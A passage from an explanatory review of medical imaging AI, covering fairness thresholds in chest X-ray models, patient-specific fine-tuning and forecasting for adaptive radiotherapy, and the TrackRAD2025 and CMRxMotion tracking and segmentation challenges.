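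Removing information about age can still reduce errors at the threshold. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased linear traces of age, sex and race from the features of models tested on CheXpert, which narrowed age gaps in underdiagnosis. Kim and colleagues had removed age together with two heart conditions and found no systematic narrowing of the age gaps in AUC. Information about age may mainly raise or lower a whole group's scores. Erasing it would then change which patients fall below the threshold without much changing their ranking, which could explain both results. Neither study tested this explanation.

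Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model. Separate thresholds require few resources, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already listed their drawbacks. The hospital must know each patient's group, self-reported race has unclear boundaries, and combining sex, age and race creates so many groups that each has too few patients to set a reliable threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues cite one alternative that avoids sorting patients by race. Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

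Adjusting a threshold can only make a model agree with its labels more evenly across groups, and it is still unclear whether those labels are equally accurate for every group. Lotfinia and colleagues found similar AUCs, but this does not settle the question, because a model can reproduce a doctor's oversights as consistently as correct diagnoses. In 2025, Yang and colleagues used expert labels, which avoid the errors of software that extracts labels from reports, but radiologists may still miss the same disease in the same patients. Diagnoses confirmed by CT, laboratory tests or the later course of the illness would be a better standard, but the three large American collections mostly lack them.

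## A rectal tumour that changes shape between treatment days

Doctors usually plan a course of radiotherapy on a single scan. They outline the tumour and the organs they want to spare, and software calculates beams that concentrate the dose on the tumour. The patient then returns for five to 35 treatment sessions, called fractions, and gas, stool and urine change the shape of the organs in the pelvis somewhat from day to day.

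Adaptive radiotherapy adjusts the treatment plan as the patient's anatomy changes. The review *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* describes an offline form, in which staff rescan the patient, redraw the outlines and replan between appointments. In the online form, they do all of this at the start of a fraction, while the patient lies on the treatment table. Some hospitals do this with an MR-linac, which combines an MRI scanner with the linear accelerator that produces the beam.

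Online adaptive radiotherapy is slow. A rectal cancer session can take up to 45 minutes, of which staff spend 20 to 30 editing outlines by hand, according to *Incorporating patient-specific information for the development of rectal tumor auto-segmentation models* (Kensen, Simões and colleagues, 2024). The bladder keeps filling meanwhile, so slow outlining can make the new plan out of date before the beam is switched on.

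Tumours are also harder for a network to outline than organs. According to *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), image contrast largely defines the edge of an organ, but the edge of a tumour is often ambiguous and differs from patient to patient. Radiotherapists call the visible tumour the gross tumour volume. They draw a clinical target volume around it to include tissue where cancer may have spread unseen, then add a safety margin for movement and small errors.

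### Four methods, ten test patients

Kensen and colleagues collected 243 MRI scans from 49 people with rectal cancer, nearly all of whom had five fractions on an MR-linac. They trained nnU-Nets on 29 of these patients, monitored training on 10 and tested on the other 10. Two radiation therapists drew the reference outlines after treatment had ended. For fraction 1 they used endoscopy reports, diagnostic MRI and the advice of three doctors. They then copied that outline onto each later scan and adjusted it. The team compared four methods on the 39 test scans from fractions 2 to 5:

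1. The scan-only network receives the day's MRI and returns an outline. It uses nothing from the patient's earlier fractions.
2. The scan-plus-outline network has a second input channel. A program shifts and rotates the fraction 1 scan to match the day's scan, moves the fraction 1 outline with it, and feeds the moved outline to the network along with the day's scan. One network serves all patients.
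3. First-fraction fine-tuning starts from the scan-only network and trains all its layers for five more rounds on one patient's fraction 1 scan and outline. The resulting network outlines that patient's tumour in fractions 2 to 5.
4. Cumulative fine-tuning repeats the process after every fraction, using all of the patient's scans so far. A five-fraction course therefore needs four networks, each for a single day.

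Both kinds of fine-tuning reduce the same loss as ordinary training, but average it over only one patient's scans. Fine-tuning adult models on children made them worse on adults, but worse performance on other patients does no harm here because the network will be used only on that patient's scans.

| Method | Median 95% Hausdorff distance | Range | Tumour coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 22.0 mm | 6.1–76.6 mm | 17% |
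| Scan plus first outline | 9.9 mm | 2.5–38.2 mm | 47% |
| Fine-tuned on fraction 1 | 6.4 mm | 2.4–17.8 mm | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on all earlier fractions | 4.8 mm | 1.7–26.9 mm | 85% |
| Manual outline | – | – | 92% |

To measure coverage, the team added a 5 mm margin to each outline (2.5 mm to the left and right) and calculated how much of the tumour on a second scan, taken after treatment, lay inside the expanded outline. They averaged this over each patient's fractions and reported the coverage that 90% of patients reached. There were ten test patients, so a method could fail completely on one of them without lowering its reported coverage. The comparison slightly favours the manual outlines over the networks, because the therapists drew the tumour on the second scan by adjusting their outline from the first, so both outlines reflect the same drawing habits.

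The scan-only network was unusually weak. In 10 of the 39 scans its outline did not touch the tumour, and in two more it drew nothing. Other groups have reported Dice scores of 0.74 to 0.87 for rectal tumours on the same type of MRI. Kensen and colleagues suggest those groups did better because they had more patients or used a separate step to find the tumour first. The fall from 22.0 to 4.8 mm therefore probably overstates what fine-tuning would add to a good general model. The differences between the three methods that use earlier fractions are more informative.

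### Why position was not enough

Giving the network the old outline more than halved the median error. The network now located the tumour but still did not trace its edges reliably, probably because it received the fraction 1 outline without the fraction 1 scan. The outline shows where the tumour was, but not how bright it looks next to the patient's rectal wall. Fine-tuning uses both the scan and the outline, so it can adjust the weights to that tumour's contrast.

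The same group had earlier used a similar second channel for the mesorectum, the fatty tissue around the rectum, with good results (a median Dice score of 0.89). The mesorectum is a normal structure that varies in much the same way in everyone, but a tumour's shape depends on its stage and where it grew, so it is hard to predict from other patients' tumours.

A single earlier scan also shows only one state of the rectum. In two patients whose rectal filling changed a lot, the network fine-tuned on fraction 1 marked too little of the tumour at fractions 4 and 5. The cumulative method did significantly better from fraction 4 onwards than at fraction 2, presumably because a larger set of scans is more likely to include a day like the current one. It's less clear that the extra retraining saves work, because the two fine-tuning methods did not differ significantly in added path length, the length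 of boundary someone would have to redraw, which tracks editing time well.

### The patient who defeated the best method

In one test patient, gas and stool deformed the tumour so much, and left so little contrast around it, that the manual outline at fraction 3 no longer agreed with the earlier ones. The cumulative method's 95% Hausdorff distance was 17.8 mm at fraction 2, 26.9 mm at fraction 3 and 13.2 mm at fraction 4. The scan-only network found no tumour at fraction 3.

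The ranges in the table suggest that retraining on fraction 2 made this patient's fraction 3 outline worse. At fraction 2 the two fine-tuning methods are identical, since both have trained only on fraction 1. First-fraction fine-tuning had a maximum error of 17.8 mm across all test scans, including this patient's fraction 3. The cumulative method, which had also trained on fraction 2, had an error at least 9 mm larger on that scan. A single case cannot show why, but training on the second scan may have biased the network towards a shape and contrast that were gone by fraction 3.

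### Prostate: a target that changes less

The prostate lies next to the rectum and bladder, so the same daily changes move it too. In *Patient specific deep learning based segmentation for magnetic resonance guided prostate radiotherapy*, Fransson, Tilly and Strand (2022) trained a separate network for each of 17 patients on that patient's first scan alone, rather than fine-tuning an existing network. According to Kensen and colleagues, the networks' accuracy on the rectum varied considerably as its volume changed.

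In *Prior knowledge based deep learning auto-segmentation in magnetic resonance imaging-guided radiotherapy*, Kawula, Vagni and colleagues (2023) found that personalised networks outlined organs better than generic ones. They also tried networks that predict a deformation field and judged them unsuitable for organs with large volume changes. This makes sense because the field has to stretch an earlier outline to fit the organ's current shape, and the usual penalty for abrupt changes in displacement discourages the large local stretches needed to match a filling bladder.

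For the prostate itself, registration can be about as accurate as a personalised network. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving segmentation precision in prostate cancer adaptive radiation therapy*, used cone-beam CT, a lower-contrast form of CT taken on the treatment machine. They trained a general network on 21 patients and personalised it for five others, either by retraining on all fractions so far or by updating the previous day's network with only the newest fraction. At fraction 5 the general network's Dice score was 0.938. Personalising it raised this to 0.978 with all fractions and 0.976 with only the newest, while the treatment system's own deformable registration scored 0.977.

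Five patients are too few to settle which method is better. Hwang and colleagues used a signed-rank test, which measures how often chance alone would produce such one-sided differences. Even if one method did better in all five patients, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Yet the study reports significantly smaller dose errors for the network trained on all fractions than for registration, with an adjusted p-value of about 0.01, which five pairs can't produce. The test may have counted several fractions from one patient as if they were independent.

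Some of the change in the prostate is a steady trend. *AI-Based Detection of Temporal Changes in MR-Linac Images* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 761 men, most of whom had five fractions about two days apart. Between the first and last fractions, the prostate swelled and the bladder's volume fell. A network identified the earlier of the two scans with 95% accuracy, compared with 82% for a radiologist. A model fine-tuned only on fraction 1 is therefore trained on images taken before most of the swelling, and its errors may not cancel out over the course of treatment.

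### Head and neck: weeks of shrinkage

Treatment for head and neck cancer typically takes 30 to 35 fractions over six or seven weeks, during which tumours shrink and patients lose weight. *A digital-twin framework for forecasting treatment-day imaging with contour uncertainty* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the parotid glands, which make saliva, lost about 15% of their volume by week two and 31% by week four. The glands also moved 2 to 3 mm towards the middle of the head. If nobody updates the plan, many parotid glands receive more radiation than intended. *Quantification of head and neck cancer patients' anatomical changes during radiotherapy* (2025) notes that there is no standard rule for how much change justifies a new plan.

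One simple way to personalise a model is to include the patient's planning scan in the original training set. Kim, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of Continual Deep Learning-Based Segmentation for Personalized Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, trained two networks on 80 planning scans each. The training sets shared 60 scans. The other 20 came from the test patients for the first network and from other patients for the second. On scans taken about five weeks later, the first network had a mean Dice score of 0.83 and the second 0.80, against 0.70 for deformable registration. Most of the improvement was in glands, which had shrunk by about 10%. The score rose from 0.82 to 0.87 for the submandibular glands, under the jaw, but did not differ significantly for bones.

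The difference is much larger for tumours. *A general model for head and neck auto‐segmentation with patient pre‐treatment imaging* (Clark, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on 110 patients, each with one CT scan before treatment and another a median of 36 days later. A reference network was given only the later scan. A "patient-specific" network had the test patients' earlier scans mixed into its training data. A general network took the earlier scan and its outlines as extra inputs. The fourth method rigidly aligned the two scans and copied the old outlines across. The table gives mean Dice scores.

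| Structure | Later scan only | Earlier scan in training | Earlier scan as input | Old outline copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Left brachial plexus (nerves to the arm) | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Left parotid gland | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Lower jaw | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Spinal cord | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

For the tumour, copying an outline more than a month old worked at least as well as any network. Only 18% of the later scans used a contrast agent, compared with 82% of the earlier ones, so the old outline probably carried information that the later scans no longer showed. The jaw and spinal cord have clear edges on any CT scan, so old outlines added almost nothing. Copying those outlines did badly because the head and neck bend differently from one scan to the next.

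Kensen and colleagues did not test plain copying on rectal tumours. Their reference outlines began as copies of the fraction 1 outlines, so copying might have scored well on days when the tumour kept its shape.

### When one general model is enough

Clark and colleagues found that a general network given the earlier scan did better than a patient-specific one, the reverse of the result for rectal tumours. Two design differences help explain this. Their general network received both the earlier scan and its outlines, whereas the rectal network received only an outline. Their patient-specific network was also barely tailored to the patient, since each test patient supplied only one of its 176 training scans. In the rectal study, the last rounds of training used only one patient's scans.

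*Comparison of deep learning-based segmentation and registration using pre-treatment contours* (Kolenbrander, Kuijer and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison, also in rectal cancer, but outlines the mesorectal target instead of the tumour. An nnU-Net given only the day's MRI had a median maximum Hausdorff distance of 17.5 mm on 22 test patients. Adding the outline from the planning scan reduced this to 9.3 mm. Networks fine-tuned separately for each of the 22 patients showed no significant difference in accuracy from the general network with the outline.

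The general network was less reliable when the rectum changed a lot. When Kolenbrander and colleagues altered the test images to simulate a rectum that had emptied by 30%, the network's median Dice score fell from 0.94 to 0.91. With extreme emptying or filling, it did worse than the network that was never given the planning outline, so the old outline was now making its results worse. The 22 fine-tuned networks were the most robust under every simulated change. The team had also excluded two test patients because their planning and daily outlines disagreed. A clinic can't exclude such patients, and an old outline helps them least.

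A general model given earlier data can therefore perform about as well as a patient-specific model when the target has a fairly regular shape, as the mesorectum does, and the day's anatomy stays close to what the training data cover. Retraining helps more when the tumour's contrast is specific to the patient or the rectum varies widely, although it can fail in these cases too, as it did for the patient with the 26.9 mm error.

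A model can also use a patient's history without being retrained. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalising Deformable Image Registration with Clinical Context and Deformation History*, built a registration network that receives the planned dose, the old outlines, text from the medical record and a compressed memory of how the patient's anatomy moved before. They developed and tested it on scans from 3,473 patients. Two clinicians rated outlines for 20 cases without knowing which method had produced them. They accepted 82.5% of the new network's target outlines and 62.5% of its organ outlines, compared with 45% and 22.5% for a leading registration network without the extra information.

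"Accepted" included outlines that needed minor edits. The clinicians estimated that correcting the organ outlines would still take a median of 15 minutes, down from 26, which is a long time for a patient to lie on a treatment table. Most of the improvement came from the treatment information. Adding dose, outlines and text raised a measure of how well the images matched around the organs from 84.4% to 94.9%, and adding the patient's history raised it to 96.9%. History added 1.6 points for patients with one earlier observation and 3.5 for those with 17, so it might help little in a five-fraction course.

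The choice of registration method also matters. For lung tumours, *Automated workflow for target volume propagation* reports that foundation models improved the Dice score by up to 15% when simple alignment had carried the outlines over, but only marginally when a registration network had done so.

### Forecasting anatomy from earlier patients

If software could predict a patient's anatomy in week four, a hospital could prepare outlines and plans before they were needed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Digital Twins for Online Head-and-Neck Adaptive Proton Therapy*, tried this with CT scans of 88 people treated with protons. Accurate anatomy is especially important for protons, because the depth at which they stop depends on the tissue in their path. The method borrows the change seen in an earlier patient:

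1. It registers the earlier patient's planning scan to the new patient's planning scan, and warps the earlier patient's later scans in the same way.
2. It registers the earlier patient's warped planning scan to a warped later scan. Both now have roughly the new patient's proportions, so the remaining difference is mostly the change during treatment.
3. It applies that change to the new patient's own planning scan and outlines.

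Let A be the warp that carries the earlier patient's scans onto the new patient's body, and ψ the change that the earlier patient underwent. The forecast change is then approximately

A ∘ ψ ∘ A⁻¹

Read from right to left, this maps the new patient's scan into the earlier patient's frame, applies the earlier patient's change and maps the result back. The earlier patient's warped later scan was a poor forecast on its own, because it still had that patient's organ shapes.

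In tests on the most changed scan from each of 20 patients, the forecast raised the mean Dice score for organs from 0.49 to 0.59. However, the program chose which earlier patients to base the forecast on by comparing them with the scan it was supposed to predict. A hospital would not have that scan in advance, so the result shows only that a suitable earlier patient often exists.

The digital-twin study by Wu and colleagues, published a month later, removed this advantage. It applied every usable change from a library of 302 to each new patient and averaged the nearly 300 possible future anatomies into one outline. On ten test patients, this average was no better for the main target than the unchanged planning outline, with a Dice score of 0.739 against 0.744. The score for the right parotid gland rose from 0.751 to 0.843, probably because these glands shrink similarly in most people. The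 score for the oesophagus fell from 0.506 to 0.291, because averaging many displaced outlines of a thin tube makes the tube shrink.

The method also estimates how far each part of an outline might move. Before treatment, the standard deviation for the main target was 4.5 to 6.2 mm, depending on direction. Once the patient's first check-up scan was available, the program kept the quarter of forecasts that best matched it, without anyone having to outline the new scan. The standard deviation then fell to between 1.3 and 1.8 mm. Most of this narrowing came from discarding the roughly one in ten forecasts that clearly did not fit the patient.

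The narrower estimate was overconfident. Across all target volumes, a band of one standard deviation on either side of the forecast contained 41% of the clinicians' outline on the next scan, compared with the 68% expected under a normal distribution. The forecast was only slightly more accurate than the planning outline, with a Dice score of 0.732 compared with 0.717. The estimate may help show the directions in which a target is likely to move most, but it would be a poor basis for a safety margin.

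A bigger library would not make the forecasts much narrower, since the spread had nearly levelled off at 50 patients. The remaining uncertainty is about which course a particular person will follow, and only that person's own scans can reduce it. This problem is more serious for the rectum because, while weight loss and gland shrinkage follow a trend, the amount of gas someone will have on a given day can't be predicted from earlier patients' scans. At best, those scans could suggest a range of shapes to prepare for. *Efficient strategy for magnetic resonance image-guided adaptive radiotherapy of rectal cancer* proposes a library of reference plans as a quicker alternative to full adaptation, which adds an average of 15 to 29 minutes between the scan and irradiation.

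### The costs of a model per patient

Staffing is a bigger obstacle to retraining than computing time. Hwang and colleagues' retraining took 104 seconds with one fraction and about 420 seconds with four, and updating with only the newest fraction took about 100 seconds every time. Since fractions are usually at least a day apart, even a much slower method would finish in time. But Kensen and colleagues note that someone would have to run the retraining after each fraction and that the hospital would need suitable hardware and quality assurance. Kolenbrander and colleagues consider fine-tuning for each patient too resource-intensive for clinical use.

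General systems are getting faster. *One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent* (Pan, Luca and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produces outlines and a new plan from a cone-beam CT in under two minutes, for a clinician to approve. Medical physicists judged 93% to 99% of its plans for ordinary X-ray treatment acceptable, depending on the part of the body. The rest broke at least one dose limit that the original plan had met, so someone still has to check every plan.

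Fine-tuning also depends on good outlines of the earlier scans. Kensen and colleagues trained their networks on outlines that therapists had drawn after treatment, without a patient waiting. In routine use, the network would have to learn from outlines made under time pressure, many of them light corrections of its own previous output. Suppose each new network copies the error in the last approved outline and adds 1 mm in the same direction, and the clinician then removes a fifth of the total error. If the first outline is perfect, the error in the approved outlines grows to 0.8, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.4 mm over four updates. If the clinician removes half the error each time, it never reaches 1 mm. Training on all earlier fractions should slow this drift because the first outline stays in the training data, along with any mistakes in it.

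General models that receive an old outline can inherit its errors in the same way, as Clark and colleagues warn. Test scores may not reveal these errors, because the rectal reference outlines for fractions 2 to 5 started as copies of fraction 1, so a mistake there could appear in both the network's output and the reference. *Test‐time adaptation‐driven patient‐specific auto‐segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines patient-specific networks for cervical cancer with test-time adaptation, which needs no outlines of the new scans. This could reduce dependence on corrected outlines, but it also removes a chance to correct the model.

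Small test sets make rare failures hard to estimate. The best rectal method failed badly in one of ten patients, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate of under 1% to about 45%. Even a larger trial would test the retraining procedure, not the network that a future patient receives. A hospital that treated 100 people a year with cumulative fine-tuning would create 400 networks and use each for one day.

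The hospital can't test each of these networks on unseen scans, because the network has trained on all of the patient's outlined scans. Staff could hold back the latest scan for testing, but it may be the most useful one for training because it may most resemble the next day's anatomy. They could also check that a new network still outlines the older scans correctly, which would catch a failed training run but not errors caused by the tumour changing shape overnight. To catch those errors, the clinician has to inspect the new outline while the patient waits, which uses up some of the time the network was meant to save.

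## Tracking a tumour while the patient breathes

A tumour in the lung, liver or pancreas moves with every breath, too quickly for a clinician to redraw the day's approved outline by hand. An MR-linac can record this movement with cine-MRI, a series of two-dimensional images taken while the beam is on. The images usually show a sagittal slice, a side view through the body, at about one to eight frames a second.

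Hospitals use these images for beam gating, in which the machine switches the beam on only while the tumour lies inside a set boundary. Some patients hold their breath for 20 to 30 seconds at a time to keep the tumour there. Gating spares healthy tissue but prolongs treatment, because the beam is often off. In beam tracking, the metal leaves that shape the beam move to follow the tumour, so the patient could breathe freely. Clinical systems find the tumour by registration or by template matching, which searches each frame for a patch resembling a reference image (Wang, Lombardo and colleagues, 2025, *TrackRAD2025 challenge dataset*). Both methods work less well when there are large changes of shape.

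In gating, the beam hits healthy tissue if the software wrongly places the tumour inside the boundary, while the opposite error only wastes time. In tracking, any error in the tumour's estimated position misdirects the beam. A one-second error in a treatment of several minutes has little effect on the total dose, but the same error can recur with every breath. If a breath takes four seconds and the software loses the tumour for one second of each, the beam is off target a quarter of the time. It is probably off in the same direction each time, so the errors don't cancel out.

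Besides moving and deforming the tumour between frames, breathing can spoil the image itself, because an MRI scanner needs time to collect its data. Movement between frames is a within-patient shift. A spoiled image is closer to an acquisition shift, although the patient causes it, not the scanner. Two public competitions help to separate these problems. TrackRAD2025 mainly tests how well models handle movement between frames, and CMRxMotion tests how well they handle spoiled images.

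### The TrackRAD2025 challenge

TrackRAD2025 used cine-MRI of 585 patients from six hospitals in the Netherlands, Germany, Australia and China. The hospitals had two makes of MR-linac, with magnets of 0.35 and 1.5 tesla. Human observers outlined the target in more than 10,000 frames from 108 patients. The organisers released data from 50 of these patients for training, along with unlabelled data from the other 477. They kept the remaining 58 labelled patients hidden and used 50 of them for the final test. In the labelled training sequences, the target's centre lay a median of 3.1 mm from its position in the first frame, but the largest displacement was 69.9 mm.

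Each program receives the first frame with a correct outline, called a prompt, and must outline the same target in every later frame. It only has to follow this target, not recognise tumours in general. Blöcker, Görts and colleagues (2026) report in *MRIgRT real-time target tracking* that each team could make two final submissions and saw neither the test images nor its scores until the organisers announced the results. Twenty of the 50 test patients came from a hospital that had supplied no training data, so the test included some shift between hospitals.

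The organisers allowed one second per frame because the competition's computers were slow, although that sounds too long for following a breath. A program that took about 950 milliseconds per frame on the competition's platform took about 109 on a good graphics card, which is fast enough for eight frames a second.

Four measures compared the predicted and true outlines: the Dice score, the 95% Hausdorff distance, the average distance between the outlines, and the distance between their centres. A fifth estimated how tracking errors would affect the radiation dose. TrackRAD2025's *Metrics* page sets out the calculation:

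1. Expand the tumour's first outline by 3 mm and blur its edge, to imitate a planned dose that falls off gradually.
2. For each frame, shift this dose by the error in the tumour's predicted centre.
3. Average the shifted doses over all frames.
4. Find the D98%, the dose that at least 98% of the tumour receives, and compare it with the D98% for perfect tracking.

If D(x) is the planned dose at point x, eₜ the centre error in frame t, and T the number of frames, the average dose is

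D̄(x) = (1/T) · Σ D(x − eₜ)

and the relative D98% is the D98% of D̄ divided by the D98% of D. A value of 1 means no loss of dose. Brief errors have little effect on this measure. If a program tracks perfectly in 98% of frames and misses completely in the rest, its score can't fall below 0.98, because the good frames alone supply 98% of the planned dose at every point.

### How MedSAM2 carries an outline forward

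The winning team used MedSAM2, a medical version of a foundation model for video. *SAM 2* (2024) describes the original model, which follows an object through a video after a user has marked it. An image encoder first turns the new frame into a grid of feature vectors. The model then compares this grid with a memory bank, which holds the features and outlines of earlier frames. The comparison uses attention, a standard operation that gives each remembered position j a weight for each position i in the new frame:

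wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The vector qᵢ is computed from the new frame, kⱼ is computed from the memory, and d is the dimension of both. The sum runs over all remembered positions m. Position i receives an average of the remembered information, weighted by wᵢⱼ. If position i resembles tissue that was inside the tumour a moment ago, most of that information will come from inside the tumour. A decoder turns the result into a new outline, which is stored in the memory with the frame's features.

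According to *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024), the model's memory holds only seven earlier frames. It always keeps the first frame, with the user's outline, and the six most recent frames, with the model's own outlines. At eight frames a second, those six cover 0.75 seconds, while at 1.3 frames a second they cover about 4.6 seconds, roughly a whole breath.

This design lets the model use a patient's own anatomy without retraining, unlike the patient-specific fine-tuning in the previous section. But the model's mistakes also enter the memory. If the outline slips onto a nearby blood vessel, the next frame is compared partly with an outline of that vessel. At eight frames a second, an error lasting 0.75 seconds fills all six memory slots for recent frames, and only the first frame still shows the correct target.

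### Fine-tuning and point tracking

Betancourt Tarifa, Verheij and colleagues describe the winning entry in *Real-time tumor tracking for magnetic resonance-guided radiotherapy* (2026). They fine-tuned MedSAM2 on 40 labelled sequences, used the other ten to choose the best saved version of the model, and averaged its weights with those of the versions saved just before and after it. Their second method combined two models and added 296 training sequences with machine-made outlines. Elekta, which makes one of the two MR-linacs, paid for part of the work.

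The table gives mean results for the 50 hidden test patients.

| Method | Dice | Centre error | 95% Hausdorff distance | Relative D98% | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned MedSAM2 (winner) | 0.891 | 1.47 mm | 4.22 mm | 0.936 | 0.04 |
| Two MedSAM2 models, extra training data | 0.888 | 1.50 mm | 4.38 mm | 0.953 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned SAM 2 (second place) | 0.886 | 1.49 mm | 4.50 mm | 0.963 | 0.06 |
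| Point tracking (third place) | 0.876 | 1.66 mm | 4.54 mm | 0.925 | 0.02 |
| MedSAM2 without fine-tuning | 0.865 | 2.06 mm | 5.01 mm | 0.870 | – |
| First outline copied to every frame | 0.773 | – | 8.1 mm | 0.736 | – |

Fine-tuning significantly improved all five measures of accuracy and dose, but most of the gain in Dice over simple copying came from the pretrained model. MedSAM2 without fine-tuning scored 0.092 higher than copying, and the winner scored 0.118 higher. Averaging the saved versions made no measurable difference, and the two methods of Betancourt Tarifa and colleagues did not differ significantly.

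The third-placed team turned the first outline into points on the tumour's edge, tracked them with a program called CoTracker3, and converted them back into an outline in each frame. CoTracker3 had been trained only on everyday and synthetic videos, and the team did not train it further. It still scored better on every measure in the table than MedSAM2 without fine-tuning, even though MedSAM2 had been trained on a large collection of medical images. This may be because tracking points depends less on the type of tissue, but neither study tested this explanation or whether the difference could be due to chance. According to Blöcker and colleagues, point tracking was also twice as fast as the winning method and would have won if the ranking had given speed three times as much weight.

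Two registration networks had lower Dice scores, 0.851 and 0.836. A program based on cross-correlation, a classical way of matching image patches, scored 0.842. These methods are closer to current clinical practice, but Betancourt Tarifa and colleagues did not compare their model directly with a hospital's own tracking system.

Whether the winner is as accurate as a person depends on how one measures human agreement. Blöcker and colleagues compared observers' outlines with their consensus and found a Dice score of 0.891 and a 95% Hausdorff distance of 4.2 mm, almost the same as the winner's results. Wang, Lombardo and colleagues instead took medians across observers and patients and reported a Dice score of 0.94, apparently for the same patients. Both calculations favoured the observers, because their outlines had helped form the consensus.

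### Failures in individual patients

After the competition, the organisers released 30 of the 50 test sequences, and Betancourt Tarifa and colleagues examined the winning model's outlines frame by frame. In 20 of the 30, the 95% Hausdorff distance exceeded 5 mm in at least some frames, and in seven it exceeded 10 mm. These errors affected 3% of frames in the median sequence and typically lasted 0.81 seconds, but in 13 sequences they affected more than 10% of frames, and in a few they were prolonged.

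Sometimes the outline drifted off the tumour and then returned. More often it stayed on the tumour but part of its edge was wrong. In six sequences, the model also misplaced the tumour's centre by more than 5 mm in at least 5% of frames. The median relative D98% was 0.761 in these six and 1.000 in the other 24. If tracking were otherwise perfect, a score of 0.761 would require errors in at least 24% of frames, so one short lapse could not cause it. The winner's mean score of 0.936 therefore combines many patients with almost no estimated loss and a few with a considerable loss. Across all 50 test patients, ten scored below 0.90.

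Privacy rules prevented the release of the other 20 sequences, all from the hospital that had supplied no training data. The frame-by-frame analysis therefore left out the patients most likely to reveal a problem with distribution shift. The average results are somewhat reassuring, because this hospital treated 20 of the 25 test patients scanned on 0.35-tesla machines, and the model's accuracy was broadly similar for the two types of machine. That average could still hide failures in a few of these patients.

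Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference outlines. In *Automated annotation error detection and correction*, Görts, de Smet and colleagues (2026) used SAM 2 to find human outlines that did not fit the rest of their sequence. The program flagged nine of 300 frames, and two radiation oncologists both rejected the human outline in eight. But when Blöcker and colleagues ran a similar check on the final test set, removing the suspicious frames (5.2% of the total) raised the mean Dice score by only 0.0012. Labelling mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

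### Flat images and estimated doses

A sagittal slice cannot show movement to the left or right. In one test patient, the tumour moved partly or completely out of the slice in several frames, and all five leading programs did markedly worse than usual. One of the oncologists in the study by Görts and colleagues could not choose between the outlines for one patient and would have needed a three-dimensional scan. Researchers are investigating three-dimensional cine-MRI, but two-dimensional images remain the clinical standard, according to *Validating a T1-weighted cine MRI for a 1.5T MR-Linac with temporal resolution appropriate for respiratory motion*.

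The competition's rules made this limitation worse by treating the target as always visible. If a program drew nothing in a frame where observers had marked the target, it received a Dice score of 0 and a distance error as large as the image. One team drew nothing in 104 frames and finished tenth. It would have finished third if it had repeated its last outline in those frames, as TrackRAD2025 advised teams to do. Repeating the outline improves a program's score but could be dangerous during treatment, because it may keep the beam on after the tumour has left the slice, when an empty outline could stop it.

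The dose estimate uses only the centre of the predicted outline, so an outline twice as large as the tumour scores a perfect 1 if its centre is right. It can't measure the harm from errors along the tumour's edge, which were the more common kind. It also ignores the tumour's change of shape, the dose to neighbouring organs and the delay between taking an image and moving the beam. Human observers scored only 0.900 against their own consensus, so small differences between the leading programs probably mean little. Betancourt Tarifa and colleagues warn against treating the estimate as evidence of better treatment. The low scores in six sequences are still a useful warning because they reflect large errors in position, but they don't measure the dose those patients received.

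### When breathing spoils the image

TrackRAD2025 provides little evidence about how well models track tumours in poor images. On the 0.35-tesla machines, image quality drops while the gantry, the rotating structure that carries the beam source, is moving. The organisers chose the labelled sequences to avoid these images, which a hospital can't do during treatment.

Breathing is especially harmful to heart MRI, because a standard scan combines data from several heartbeats, normally while the patient holds their breath. The scanner doesn't record pixels directly. It measures the image's spatial frequencies (its coarse and fine patterns) a few at a time, and a computer reconstructs the picture from them. If the body has shifted by s(t) when the scanner measures frequency k, the result is

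F(k) · exp(−2πi k · s(t))

where F(k) is the value for a body that has not moved. A constant shift would simply move the whole picture. During breathing, s(t) changes from one measurement to the next, so the computer combines data from different positions, which produces blur and faint repeated copies of the anatomy.

The CMRxMotion competition of 2022 tested how well networks perform on images affected by breathing motion. Its dataset, described in *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), came from 40 healthy volunteers, each scanned four times in one session. For the four scans, the volunteers held their breath as instructed, held it for half as long, breathed freely, and breathed intensively. Each person stayed in the same scanner with the same settings, so differences between the scans came mainly from breathing. From every scan, the organisers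 took one three-dimensional image of the heart at its fullest and one at its most contracted, giving 320 images in total. Two radiologists graded the motion in each image as mild, intermediate or severe.

In the segmentation task, teams outlined the heart's two ventricles and the muscle around the left one, and the organisers tested their entries on images from 15 volunteers. The two teams that tied for first place had Dice scores of about 0.94 for the left ventricle, 0.92 for the right and 0.87 for the muscle. The lowest-ranked team scored 0.82, 0.64 and 0.68. The winners scored lower on the muscle partly because it is thin. Both had a shorter 95% Hausdorff distance for the muscle than for the left ventricle.

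These scores leave out every image with severe motion, because the radiologists could not provide reliable reference outlines for them. The best networks worked well on images still good enough for diagnosis, but the competition did not measure how well they work on worse ones. The published averages also combine mild and intermediate motion, so they don't show how much accuracy the networks lost as breathing became more disruptive.

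Several teams trained their networks on simulated motion. One method shifts a clean image back and forth in a sine pattern to mimic breathing and alters the frequency data to match. A team that tied for second place compared three strengths of simulated motion and found that moderate motion worked best, while heavy motion distorted the images too much. However, one of the winning teams used a modified nnU-Net and imitated motion only by blurring and sharpening images, so realistic simulation may help but was not necessary for a top result.

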